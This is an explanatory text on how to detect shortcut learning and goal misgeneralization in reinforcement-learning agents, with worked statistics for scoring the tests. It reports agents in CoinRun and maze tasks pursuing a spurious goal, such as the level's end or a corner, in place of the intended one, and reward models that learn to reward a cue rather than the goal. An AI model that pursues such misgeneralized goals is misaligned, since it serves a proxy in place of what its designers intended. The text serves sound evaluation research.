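Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a run with α = 1, trained only on distinguishing levels, to estimate the highest return to expect. Even an ideal agent would not get full reward, because walls cut off the goal in some of their test levels. The α = 1 run works as a reference in the cheese maze because a cheese that is not in the corner could be almost anywhere, so avoiding the corner does little to help an agent find it.

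### Eight driving and manipulation tasks

Ding and colleagues knew of no benchmark for spurious correlations among the features an agent observes, so they built one with four driving tasks and four robot-arm tasks. The agents observe the scene as lists of numbers rather than camera images.

*Brightness* is a driving task with a distraction link:

1. In training, the agent drives either in the daytime with many vehicles around it or in the evening with none.
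2. It observes 24 numbers and outputs two control values at each step, for up to 100 steps per episode.
3. Training lasts 100,000 steps, during which the agent never meets evening traffic or an empty road by day.
4. At test time, the experimenters swap the pairing, so the evening has heavy traffic and the daytime has none.

*Door* is a robot-arm task with a composition link:

1. In training, the handle is low when the door is close to the arm and high when the door is far away.
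2. The agent observes 22 numbers and outputs eight control values, 20 times a second for up to 15 seconds.
3. Training lasts a million steps.
4. At test time, close doors have high handles and far doors have low ones.

The table shows the results for a standard agent trained with SAC. Each score is a fraction of the reward that the same kind of agent earned without the shift, so the baseline is 1.00 for every task.

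| Task | Type of link | In training | After the shift | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Composition | Pedestrian crosses only on green | Pedestrian crosses on red | 0.81 |
| CarType | Distraction | Trucks are slow, motorcycles fast | Trucks are fast, motorcycles slow | 0.63 |
| Lift | Distraction | Green cube on the left, red on the right | Sides swapped | 0.58 |
| Brightness | Distraction | Heavy traffic by day, none in the evening | Traffic swapped | 0.56 |
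| Stack | Composition | Cube and target plate on the same side | On opposite sides | 0.26 |
| Wipe | Distraction | The slant of a dirty strip matches the side a cube is on | Sides swapped | 0.16 |
| Behavior | Composition | The other car always accelerates | The other car always slows down to block | 0.13 |
| Door | Composition | Near door has a low handle, far door a high one | Heights swapped | 0.08 |

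The standard agent lost reward in all eight tasks. An agent can earn some reward without finishing a task, so a score of 0.08 does not mean that it opened 8% of the doors. Composition links reduced reward more on average, with a mean score of 0.32 against 0.48 for distraction links. But Crossing, the task with the smallest drop, is also a composition task, so the type of link predicts the size of the drop poorly.

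The distraction tasks are easier to interpret. In Lift, the arm has already practised picking up a cube on the right side of the table, and only the cube's colour is new. If the arm fails, colour is the likely cause. In Stack, the arm might fail because it inferred the plate's position from the cube's, or because it has to carry the cube across the table, which it never practised in training. Door has the same ambiguity, since reaching for a low handle on a distant door is also a new movement.

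Behavior hardly contains a planted correlation. The other car is always aggressive in training, so the agent never has a reason to notice how that car behaves. The experimenters then change the car's behavior, and for the first time the agent faces a car that blocks it.

All the agents in the comparison trained on the linked versions, so there are no controls trained without the links to help separate reliance on the links from task difficulty. An agent trained with the paper's robust method scored 0.98 or more on the shifted versions of Brightness, Behavior, Crossing, CarType and Lift, so at least those five tasks are solvable. It reached only 0.61 on Door, so some of the standard agent's drop there may reflect a harder task. The links also had no exceptions in training, as in the 1,000/0 row, so the results do not show whether a few exceptions would have prevented the drops.

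### Confusing Minigrid

In the corridor and in Ding and colleagues' tasks, the reward is correct, but the agent may learn the wrong rule. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, planted correlations to study errors in the reward itself. A *reward model* learns from comparisons between pairs of recorded episodes to predict which one a person would prefer, and an agent then trains on the model's rewards. If the model learns to reward the cue instead of the goal, even an agent that learns perfectly from those rewards will do the wrong thing.

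The Confusing Minigrid benchmark has six small grid-world tasks. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water and can see its surface, which ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water coincides with success, although the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere. One of these tasks adds obstacles that sometimes halt the agent elsewhere, which gives the reward model a chance to learn that calm water is not the goal. Another adds lava, which carries a penalty, to test whether an agent that pursues the wrong goal still avoids danger.

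The other three tasks link the goal to a position or colour, and the link holds with a probability of 90% in training:

- In Lava-Position, the goal is usually in one particular cell, but it can be elsewhere at test time.
- In Go to Door, the correct door is usually in the upper wall, although all four walls have doors. At test time it can be in any wall.
- In Fetch, the agent has to pick up a key. Most keys are yellow in training and most other objects are not, while at test time every colour is equally likely.

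In Go to Door, a policy that always picks the upper door would succeed about 90% of the time in training, but only 25% of the time at test if the four walls were equally likely.

The results varied widely between training runs. With the standard method for learning a reward model, the average return in the basic lava task was 8.70, with a spread of 12.83 across five runs. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how many of the five runs learned the spurious goal. A single run can therefore be misleading. Even with five runs, if 20% of runs take a shortcut, there is a 33% chance that none of the five will. All the methods they tried did poorly on Go to Door, which limits what can be learned from that task about the planted link.

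### A cue that gives away the best action

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* introduces SpuriousFeatureWrapper, a tool that can add a planted cue to an existing simulated task. The paper demonstrates it on CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, for a maximum score of 500. The agent normally observes four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. The tool adds eight more, which encode a signal correlated with the best action during training but are pure noise at test time.

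The experimenters compared a standard PPO agent that saw all 12 numbers with one that saw only the original four.

| Version of CartPole | All 12 numbers, training | All 12 numbers, test | Original four, training | Original four, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Longer pole | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Heavier pole | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

The agent that saw only the original numbers solved the task without the cue. On the first two versions, it even scored higher in training than the standard agent, so the standard agent came to depend on features that had not raised its score. With the heavier pole, the cue helped in training, and an agent without it might unavoidably have fallen from 490 to about 347, but the standard agent fell to 14.

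These scores show that the agent's actions depended heavily on the added numbers, but it may also have learned something about balancing a pole that the noise obscured. The paper's analysis of feature importance showed that the agent used both the original and the added numbers. Holding the eight added numbers at a constant, neutral value would be a less disruptive test. Training a control agent on all 12 numbers, with noise in the added eight from the start, would show whether the extra inputs themselves make the task harder.

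### From planted cues to natural ones

The CartPole cue is unusually direct, since few simulators include a hint about the best action alongside the sensor readings. Natural cues, such as the timer in Sonic, tend to be less direct. Experimenters also choose the strength of a planted correlation, often making it strong enough to produce a clear effect. Their results show that an agent can learn a shortcut under those conditions, but not how often ordinary training tasks contain such cues or how often agents exploit them.

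Some natural cues also always appear together, like the right-hand end of the level and the final wall in CoinRun, and a test that works on a single planted colour might not separate them. Planting a cue also does not test how well experimenters can find unknown cues, because they know from the start where to look.

If a test flags all 20 agents known to rely on a planted cue, it could still miss up to 14% of such agents, at the 95% confidence level. This figure applies only to cues and agents like those in the study.

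Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared benchmarks for methods meant to make neural networks less dependent on spurious correlations. They found that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another, and that some benchmarks were not meaningful measures of performance. They advise practitioners to choose methods using the benchmark most similar to their own problem. Their work concerns neural networks in general, but there is no obvious reason to expect benchmarks to agree more in reinforcement learning.

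A planted correlation should copy the suspected natural cue as closely as possible. If an audit finds the box in the top-right corner in 98% of levels, the experimenter should plant a position cue at 98%, in mazes of the same size and with the same training method. A floor colour that matches the box every time would be easier to build, but a test that detects reliance on the colour could still miss an agent that goes to the corner.

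## Changing the factor at test time

To find out whether a trained agent goes to the box or to the corner, an evaluator has to put the box somewhere else and see where the agent goes. The procedure is the same for planted and natural cues:

1. Freeze the policy, so that the agent cannot learn from the test levels.
2. Choose one factor to change, such as the position of the box.
3. Copy a set of ordinary levels and change only that factor in the copies, keeping the walls, the starting position and the time limit.
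4. Write down where an agent that follows the cue would go in the changed levels, and where an agent that follows the intended rule would go.
5. Run the agent in both versions of each level, and record where it goes as well as how much reward it earns.

If the agent sees only the current image, freezing the network's parameters is enough to keep one change from affecting its response to the next. Some agents have a memory that lasts from one step to the next, so an earlier change can still affect how they respond to a later one. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, caution that their test method would not work well for repeated changes with such agents. It is safer to make one change per episode and clear the memory between episodes.

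Changing only one factor can be difficult. Atrey and colleagues use the term *fat-hand intervention* for a change that accidentally alters something else that matters, such as the length of the agent's walk. The evaluator can keep the walk the same length by moving the box to a cell as many steps from the start as the corner is.

Writing predictions down guards against explanations that would fit any result. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 46 claims that researchers had made about agents based on saliency maps, and found more direct experimental evidence for only three. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver in a game but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment could refute that. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which feature matters, what the agent has learned from it and what behaviour should follow. In the box maze, the claim could be that the agent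 has learned to head for the top-right corner, so it will go there even when the box is in the bottom right.

The evaluator also needs to predict how an agent that cannot cope with the changed level would behave. It might get stuck or wander, for example. Without this prediction, the evaluator may mistake any failure to reach the box for a shortcut.

### CoinRun and the fixed cheese

Several later studies build on two experiments by Langosco and colleagues. In the first, they trained agents on CoinRun with the coin in its usual place by the right-hand wall. The agents learned with PPO from images of the game, in 100,000 generated levels and over 200 million steps.

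The experimenters put the coin at a random spot that the character could reach. An agent that had learned to seek the coin would go to it, while one that had learned to go right would carry on to the end of the level. The trained agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, consistently across training runs. It still got past the obstacles, so it had kept its skills. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, so a count of collected coins is hard to interpret without a chance baseline. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin in the middle of the level, and their agent also typically ignored it.

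In the second experiment, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. The standard game puts the cheese in a random place, but the experimenters fixed it in the top-right corner during training. When they placed the cheese randomly again for the test, the mouse still went to the corner.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later examined agents from this study in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They note that the mazes have no loops, so only one direct route leads to each cell. To reach the corner directly, the mouse had to turn correctly at every junction, which a lost mouse would rarely have done.

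Moving the coin shows that the agent is not following the coin, but it does not show which cue the agent follows instead. In the CoinRun test levels, an agent that goes right and an agent that seeks the final wall both end up at that wall. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two with a wall that the character could pass through.

### Why 100,000 levels did not prevent the shortcut

CoinRun's 100,000 training levels varied a great deal in layout and obstacles, but the coin's position, the one factor that mattered, was always the right-hand end of the level.

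Compare two policies that are equally good at getting past obstacles, one that goes to the coin and one that goes right. Let dᵢ be the coin-seeking policy's reward in level i minus the other policy's reward. Over N training levels, its average advantage is

(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N.

Both policies reach the coin, so every dᵢ is 0, and the average is 0 whether N is 10 or 100,000. If 1% of the coins had been elsewhere, about 1,000 of the 100,000 levels could have rewarded the agent for seeking the coin.

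The varied layouts taught the agents to handle unfamiliar levels. Langosco and colleagues list this kind of diversity as a precondition for goal misgeneralization. Without it, agents tend to memorise action sequences that fail when the level changes, which is a capability failure. Adding more layouts can therefore make an agent better at navigating to the wrong location.

### Where to put the object

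When the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the agent's route doesn't show which of the two it is heading for. Mini and colleagues therefore looked for a *decision square*, the cell where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separate. They generated 10,000 random mazes and discarded those with no decision square or with the cheese still in the five-by-five block at the top right, which left 5,239.

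The agent they studied most had trained with the cheese anywhere in that five-by-five block. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining mazes. It was less likely to do so when the cheese was far from the corner or from the decision square. A statistical model using three such distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The agents trained with the cheese in the corner cell, or in a two-by-two block there, did not pursue cheese outside the five-by-five block.

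The agent trained on the larger block might pass a test that always put the cheese near its route and fail one that always put it far away. An evaluator should therefore try many positions and report the result for each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with 122 copies of one maze that differed only in the cheese's position. They coloured each cell of the maze according to the agent's return when the cheese was there. The map shows which positions an agent can handle, but it covers only one maze and one of the eight agents they trained with each method.

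### Hiding a cue or breaking its link

In the video game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is a cue for the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) used two modified versions of the game to test whether trained agents relied on this cue. In NoEnemy, the opponent is invisible but still plays. In LazyEnemy, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball.

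Both versions belong to HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games described by Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes values in a game's memory while the game runs. For LazyEnemy, it checks the ball's horizontal speed and resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

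An agent that normally scored highly failed to catch the ball when the opponent was hidden. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) gives an example in which the agent chooses the correct action when the opponent is visible, but moves down and misses the ball when the opponent is hidden. Agents also did worse when the opponent stopped moving.

Hiding the opponent shows that the agent's actions depend on seeing it, but not how. The agent may infer the ball's height from the opponent's, or the network may respond erratically to a screen with only one paddle. LazyEnemy may be more informative because the opponent is still visible but its position is now misleading. An agent that relies on the opponent should move towards the height where the opponent has stopped, while an agent that follows the ball should play as before. To tell these apart, the evaluator has to record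 the position of the agent's paddle as well as the score.

A test that removes one cue can also miss a shortcut if the agent can rely on another cue instead. An agent playing Sonic might do just as well without the timer because it can still use the clouds.

Removing the causal factor can make an agent appear to ignore that factor. When Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the maze, their main agent tended to go towards the top-right corner. But the same agent reached the cheese in most of the test mazes that contained it, so the agent may go to the corner only when there is no cheese.

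The way an evaluator alters a cue can affect the result. Atrey and colleagues studied Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which saliency maps unexpectedly highlighted the displayed score. They suspected that the agent used the score to guide its route, much as an agent could use the timer in Sonic. They tried four changes:

- keeping the displayed score at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down
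- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps

All four changes affected the agent's reward, typically because the agent died early, but the size of the effect differed. An evaluator who tried only one could easily overestimate or underestimate how much the agent relied on the score. The saliency maps looked similar in all four cases, so they would not have revealed the difference.

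### Swapping the pairing and setting cues against each other

A swap keeps the cue and the causal factor but reverses how they are paired. After a swap in the maze with two themes, an agent that follows the floor colour goes to the wrong corner every time. If the evaluator painted every floor white instead, the same agent might guess and still find the box half the time. The swap therefore lowers the agent's success rate more, and the corner the agent goes to shows how it uses the cue.

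The needless web searches in *Spurious Tool Use* came from a similar test. In training, a pair of answer tags appeared with factual questions, which the agent usually answered by searching the web. The experimenters then added the tags to mathematics questions, which required the agent to run code.

Swapping the cue does not show whether the agent could manage without it. An agent that goes to the wrong corner on a blue floor might still find the box on a white one, so both tests are worth running.

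When two features always identified the target in training, the evaluator can separate them at test time to see which has more influence on the agent. Suppose the target was always a red box, and no other object was red or a box. The evaluator can put a red ball in one corner and a blue box in another, and see which the agent chooses. Each object must appear equally often in each corner. An agent that always picks the red ball might still use shape to choose between two red objects. Picking the ball is a mistake only if the designers have specified that the target is "the box" rather than "the red object". Langosco and colleagues ran a test of this kind with a yellow gem and a red line.

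### Pushing the agent off its usual path

In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent's own habits create the correlation, so the evaluator has to move the agent instead of an object. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) try three ways to do this on Amidar. They make the agent take 10 or 20 random actions partway through a game, start it from a position in a human player's game, or start it from the middle of another agent's game.

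The agent has to be able to recover from its new position. Lan and colleagues made simulated robots take over from each other, using only positions from the more successful half of each agent's runs. The original agents rarely failed when they continued from these positions, so success was possible.

This kind of test can show that an agent depends on its usual path, but not which feature of the path it uses. Witty and colleagues point out that the new situation may differ from the usual one in several ways, so they built a version of Amidar in which they could change one thing before the game began.

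In Amidar, the player earns reward by covering new segments of a grid while avoiding enemies. In one example, marking a single segment as already covered cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, although it left less to cover. After changes to the covered segments or the starting position, agents mostly stood still and often died without covering any segments. New agents trained with these two changes earned 77% and 90% of the normal reward, so the changed games were playable. Standing still is a capability failure and isn't evidence that the agent was pursuing a different goal.

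Blüml and colleagues also favour changes that make a game easier, because added difficulty then cannot explain a lower score. In one version of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, all the cars stand still. Every type of agent the researchers tried did worse overall on modified versions of 17 games. In a separate study with 128 people and 15 games, people adapted far better than the agents.

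They conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts. But a game that is easier for people can be unfamiliar to an agent that has only seen moving cars. Like the agents that stood still in Amidar, such an agent might fail without following any particular cue.

### Crossing two factors

A *crossed design* tests every combination of two factors, so it can distinguish between explanations that a single change could not. Suppose the agent in the two-theme maze starts in the bottom-right corner and has time to visit the top-right or the bottom-left corner, but not both. The evaluator takes 50 wall layouts and makes four versions of each, one for every combination of floor colour and box position. The table shows where three kinds of agent would go.

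| Floor | Box | Seen in training? | Agent that seeks the box | Agent that follows the floor colour | Agent that always goes to the top right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Top right | Yes | Top right | Top right | Top right |
| Blue | Bottom left | No | Bottom left | Top right | Top right |
| Grey | Top right | No | Top right | Bottom left | Top right |
| Grey | Bottom left | Yes | Bottom left | Bottom left | Top right |

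The evaluator needs the grey floors to distinguish an agent that follows the floor colour from one that always goes to the top right, because the two behave the same on blue floors. An agent that cannot cope with unfamiliar combinations would fail in the same two rows as the colour-following agent, but it would be more likely to wander or get stuck than to go straight to the wrong corner.

Real agents may use both the box and the floor. Suppose an agent goes to the top right in the following numbers of levels, and to the bottom left in the rest.

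| | Box in the top right | Box in the bottom left |
|---|---|---|
| Blue floor | 49 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Grey floor | 12 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

This agent finds the box in 96 of the 100 levels with a familiar combination, but in only 22 of the other 100. Wherever the box is, changing the floor from grey to blue makes the agent go to the top right in 37 more levels out of 50, an increase of 74 percentage points. Moving the box from the bottom left to the top right adds 9 levels out of 50, or 18 percentage points, on either floor. The agent therefore relies mainly on the floor colour and, to a lesser extent, on the box's position.

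*UNMASK* (2026) uses a similar comparison to find shortcuts in text classifiers. It selects examples in which the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it, then checks whether the classifier gives the label associated with the cue more often than it does when the cue is absent. The equivalent in the maze is to compare the agent's behaviour on the two floor colours when the box is in the bottom left. The agent goes to the top right in 40 levels with a blue floor and 3 with a grey one. The grey-floor count is needed because an agent might sometimes go to the top right whatever the floor colour.

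Langosco and colleagues used a crossed comparison to examine their CoinRun agent's *critic*, which PPO trains alongside the policy to estimate how much reward is still to come. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. But the critic does not choose the agent's actions, so the experimenters still had to move the coin to find out where the agent would go.

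## Scoring the test

Average return on the changed levels is a poor score by itself, because agents that behave differently can have the same average. Brown and Young's mazes give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step. A slow agent that takes 30 steps to reach the box in every level has an average return of −1.9. An agent that reaches the box in 10 steps in 90% of levels, but takes a shortcut to the corner in the other 10% and stays there for the rest of the 200 steps, has an average return of −1.91.

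A low return also doesn't show why an agent failed. An agent that waits in the corner until time runs out earns −20, and so does one that gets stuck against a wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues so also calculate a *proxy return*, which is what the agent would earn if the goal were the corner. When distinguishing levels were rare in training, agents trained with domain randomization had a low true return in those levels but a high proxy return. This means they could still navigate but were going to the corner instead of the goal.

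### Target, cue or neither

A simpler way to get this information is to record what the agent reaches first. Brown and Young ran 100 episodes for each pair of objects and counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. In the box maze, the three outcomes are the box, the corner and neither. A high "neither" rate suggests a capability failure.

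The evaluator has to measure all three rates in the changed levels. Langosco and colleagues used levels with randomly placed coins to count how often their CoinRun agents missed the coin and reached the end. But they counted deaths and stuck agents in the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end, so that count can't show whether moving the coin made the agents die more often.

The shortcut rate is

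shortcut rate = (episodes in which the agent does what the cue suggests) / (all test episodes in distinguishing levels).

Episodes that end in "neither" stay in the denominator. Without them, an agent that got stuck in 95 of 100 levels and went to the corner in the other five would have a shortcut rate of 100%.

The score should leave out levels that cannot show which of the two rules the agent follows. When Langosco and colleagues made an agent choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they excluded cases where it had to cross the line to get to the gem. In the remaining cases it chose the gem 89% of the time.

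With many objects, a table of pairwise rates becomes hard to read. Brown and Young had 276 pairs, so they gave each object a score s and modelled the agent's choices as

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

The agent should choose an object over one that scores a point lower 73% of the time. In about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. A single list of scores can therefore summarise an agent's preferences fairly well.

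### The effect of a cue on the same levels

The *paired cue effect* measures how much a cue changes what the agent does:

paired cue effect = P(action with cue present) − P(action with cue absent).

Both probabilities come from the same levels, so differences in difficulty cancel out. *Spurious Tool Use* measures needless web searches the same way, asking each question with and without the cue. An agent can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly, so a score based only on final answers could miss the shortcut.

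Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose an agent goes to the top right in 50 of 100 mazes with a blue floor, and in 40 of the same mazes with a white floor. The cue effect is 10 percentage points. Let b be the number of mazes where the agent goes to the top right only on blue, and c the number where it does so only on white. With n mazes, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

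If b is 11 and c is 1, the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 17 points. If the evaluator had used two separate sets of 100 mazes, the interval would have run from about −4 to 24 points, and the evaluator could not have ruled out that the floor had no effect.

### The worst group

An average over all levels can conceal a group of levels in which the agent nearly always fails. *Spurious Tool Use* describes a standard measure of this,

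gap = R_max − R_avg,

where R_avg is the average failure rate and R_max is the failure rate in the worst group. Each group is one combination of cue and correct answer.

In the earlier example with two floor colours and two box positions, the agent failed in 1, 40, 38 and 3 of the 50 levels in each group. Its average failure rate was 41% and its rate in the worst group was 80%, a gap of 39 points. If 95% of the levels had used familiar combinations, as they might in training, the same agent's average failure rate would have been about 8% and the gap 72 points. An evaluator should therefore report the failure rate and number of levels for every group.

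The worst of many groups will look bad partly by chance. If an agent fails 10% of the time at each of 20 box positions and the evaluator tests 50 levels per position, the worst position will typically show a failure rate of about 18%. Testing that position again on new levels gives a fairer estimate.

### Normalized return

Return is still useful for comparing tasks whose rewards have different scales. The scores that Ding and colleagues reported for their driving and robot-arm tasks are normalized returns, with a standard SAC agent as the reference:

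normalized return = (return after the shift) / (reference agent's return without the shift).

Using the same reference for every agent matters. One method in the comparison, DBC, scored 0.01 on the door-opening task both with and without the shift. Dividing by DBC's own unshifted return would have given it a score of 1.00, although it had barely learned the task.

The ratio is misleading when returns are negative. An agent whose return falls from −1.9 to −10 would get a normalized score of 5.3, which looks like a large improvement. The ratio can also include points that any agent would earn. Blüml and colleagues therefore subtract the average score of a random agent, measured separately in the original and modified games. If a score falls from 100 to 40 and random play earns 20 in both versions, the agent has kept 25% of its advantage over random play, while the plain ratio would be 40%.

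### Success by accident

To interpret how many coins an agent collects in CoinRun, the evaluator needs an *accidental-success baseline*, the rate at which an agent that ignores the coin would still hit it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared their own training method with a standard agent trained with the coin always on the right. They tested the standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, which might suggest that it was often seeking the coin.

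Armstrong and colleagues' baseline was a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. It got the coin 55.50% of the time, only 3.63 percentage points less than the trained agent. If the baseline also played 50,000 levels, the margin of error on this difference is about 0.6 points, so chance probably doesn't explain it. But the trained agent had also learned to avoid monsters and lava. A better player survives longer and passes more coins, and Armstrong and colleagues think this could plausibly explain the whole difference. They also show the agent running past a coin and then jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely.

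The difference can be turned into a rough estimate of how often the agent seeks the coin. Suppose it does so in a share q of levels and always succeeds when it does, while in the rest it gets the coin at the baseline rate b. Its overall success rate is then p = q + (1 − q)b, so

q = (p − b) / (1 − b).

With these figures, q is about 8%. Even if none of the difference came from better survival, the agent would be seeking the coin in only about one level in twelve, or somewhat more if it sometimes died before reaching it.

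Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, calculating how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible to it. This is a better comparison if the same trained agent plays both versions, because its skill at surviving is then the same. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one Langosco's team reported, and that a member of that team confirmed the difference in baselines. The two sets of results are therefore not directly comparable.

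Langosco and colleagues' agent reached the end without the coin less often than their baseline predicted, even when every training coin had been at the end. Perhaps the agent sometimes went toward the coin when it saw it. It may also have died or got stuck more often than the baseline assumed, and so reached the end in fewer levels. Reporting how often the agent and the baseline each got the coin, reached the end without it, or did neither would help separate these explanations.

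Another option is to leave the coin at the end, as in training, and count how often the agent's path crosses a randomly chosen spot where a coin could have been. This avoids hiding anything from the agent.

### A worked example

An evaluator runs an agent in 200 mazes with the box placed at random. An agent that couldn't see the box would hit it in 12% of the mazes.

| Reached first | Levels | Rate | 95% interval |
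|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 30 | 15% | 10% to 20% |
| Corner | 150 | 75% | 69% to 81% |
| Neither | 20 | 10% | 6% to 14% |

For a rate p measured in n levels, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

For the box, this gives 0.15 ± 0.05. The interval includes the 12% baseline, so the test gives no evidence that the agent seeks the box. A blind agent would hit the box 24 times on average, and 30 times or more in about one test out of eight.

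The test does not prove that the agent always ignores the box. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) warns against treating a lack of statistical significance as evidence of no effect. If the true box rate were 20%, the top of the interval, the agent would seek the box in about 9% of levels, according to the formula for q.

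The corner rate is much more informative. A lost agent would rarely reach the corner, and an agent looking for the box would rarely reach the corner before the box. The shortcut rate is at least 75%, and probably higher, because some of the 200 randomly generated levels will not distinguish between seeking the corner and seeking the box.

The 12% baseline is also an estimate. If it came from 200 episodes, its interval would be about 7% to 17%. The evaluator can improve the comparison by running the baseline in the same mazes and putting the box well away from the route to the corner. Moving the box away lowers the baseline, which makes it easier to detect an agent that seeks the box only occasionally.

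### Why one trained agent is not enough

These intervals show how much one trained agent's results might change if it played another 200 mazes from the same generator. This is the relevant uncertainty for someone who plans to use that agent. A claim about the training method requires testing several agents, because training again with different random numbers could produce an agent that behaves differently.

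Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much such agents disagree. They trained ten agents with each of eight algorithms on three Atari games. They took 30 moments from another agent's play, made dozens of changes to each, such as removing an enemy or moving a shield, and compared the actions that the ten agents chose. Their measure is

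R = 1 − JSD / log₂ N,

where N is the number of agents and JSD is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a measure of how much several probability distributions differ. When each agent contributes one action, this equals −Σ pₐ log₂ pₐ, where pₐ is the share of agents that chose action a. If all ten choose the same action, R is 1. If five go left and five go right, R is 0.70, so a value that looks high can still mean substantial disagreement.

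After 10 million frames of training in Space Invaders, DQN agents had an average R of 0.47 in the original states and 0.36 in the changed ones. If the ten agents were spread evenly over four or five actions, R would be roughly 0.36. DQN was among the better-performing algorithms in that game, so good performance did not mean that separately trained agents would respond to a change in the same way.

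High agreement is not necessarily good. After only 50,000 frames, the DQN agents had an R of almost 1 because they all chose the same default action. Ten agents that all went to the corner would also score 1. Agents can also disagree about individual moves while heading for the same place, for example if some go up then right and others go right then up. R shows whether one agent is representative of the others, but the evaluator still needs each agent's shortcut rate.

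More episodes cannot make up for having too few agents. For example, five agents, each tested in 200 levels, might have shortcut rates of 95%, 90%, 85%, 20% and 10%. The average is 60%. Treating the 1,000 episodes as independent gives a 95% interval of 57% to 63%, although no agent has a rate near 60%. An interval based on the differences between agents would be 60% ± 51 points, which includes impossible values above 100%. The evaluator should report all five rates.

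In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of reasoning in models trained by reinforcement learning, three training runs with the same reward gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on the study's measure of behavioural dependence. Each effect was statistically significant within its own run, so a researcher who had trained only one model could have confidently reported an effect in either direction.

Agarwal and colleagues found that deep reinforcement learning studies commonly use five or fewer runs. They recommend *bootstrap* intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the results with replacement and averaging each new sample, but with only three runs these intervals were too narrow. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares several ways to calculate a 95% interval from ten runs of DQN on a simple navigation task. Four of them gave intervals that excluded the average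 estimated from 250 runs. A more cautious method gave an interval that included it, but such intervals can be too wide to be useful.

The bootstrap should draw whole agents, not individual episodes, because episodes played by the same agent are not independent. Paired levels should likewise be drawn together. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) preserves its pairing by drawing whole scenarios, so that the conditions it compares stay together.

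Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the *interquartile mean*, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results before averaging. This helps keep a few unusual runs from dominating a comparison between algorithms, but it is a bad way to summarise shortcut rates. If two agents out of ten always go to the corner and the other eight never do, the interquartile mean is zero.

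## Ruling out other explanations for a drop

A shortcut is the obvious explanation if an agent walks straight to the top-right corner in 150 of 200 mazes while the box is elsewhere. But many studies report only that a score fell after a change to the task. The score may have fallen because the agent lost its skills in the new setting, or because it follows a different cue from the one the evaluator had in mind. The change may also have made the task harder or produced images unlike any the network saw in training.

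### Lost skills

If the agent reaches the box in the top right corner of the ordinary copy but not the box in the bottom left of the changed level, the walls alone are not the problem. But the agent may have failed because it never learned to go down and left, since always finding its box in the top right during training mostly gave it practice going up and right. Mazes where the only route to the top right corner includes long detours down and left can test this without moving the box.

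Langosco and colleagues propose a more formal check, which compares two explanations of a *trajectory*, the sequence of positions and moves in an episode. In the "agent" model, the policy is heading for some goal. In the "device" model, it follows a fixed table of reactions to what is in front of it, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left". The probabilities of a trajectory τ under the two models are

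p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R,

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible tables of reactions d,

where η is the plausibility of each goal or table before anyone sees the trajectory. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if its test reward is low and the agent model gives its trajectories, on average, a higher probability than the device model does.

The experiment used a 20-by-20 grid in which every accessible square was equally likely beforehand to be the goal. Both models allow for a share ε of random moves. Because ε is unknown, the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1.

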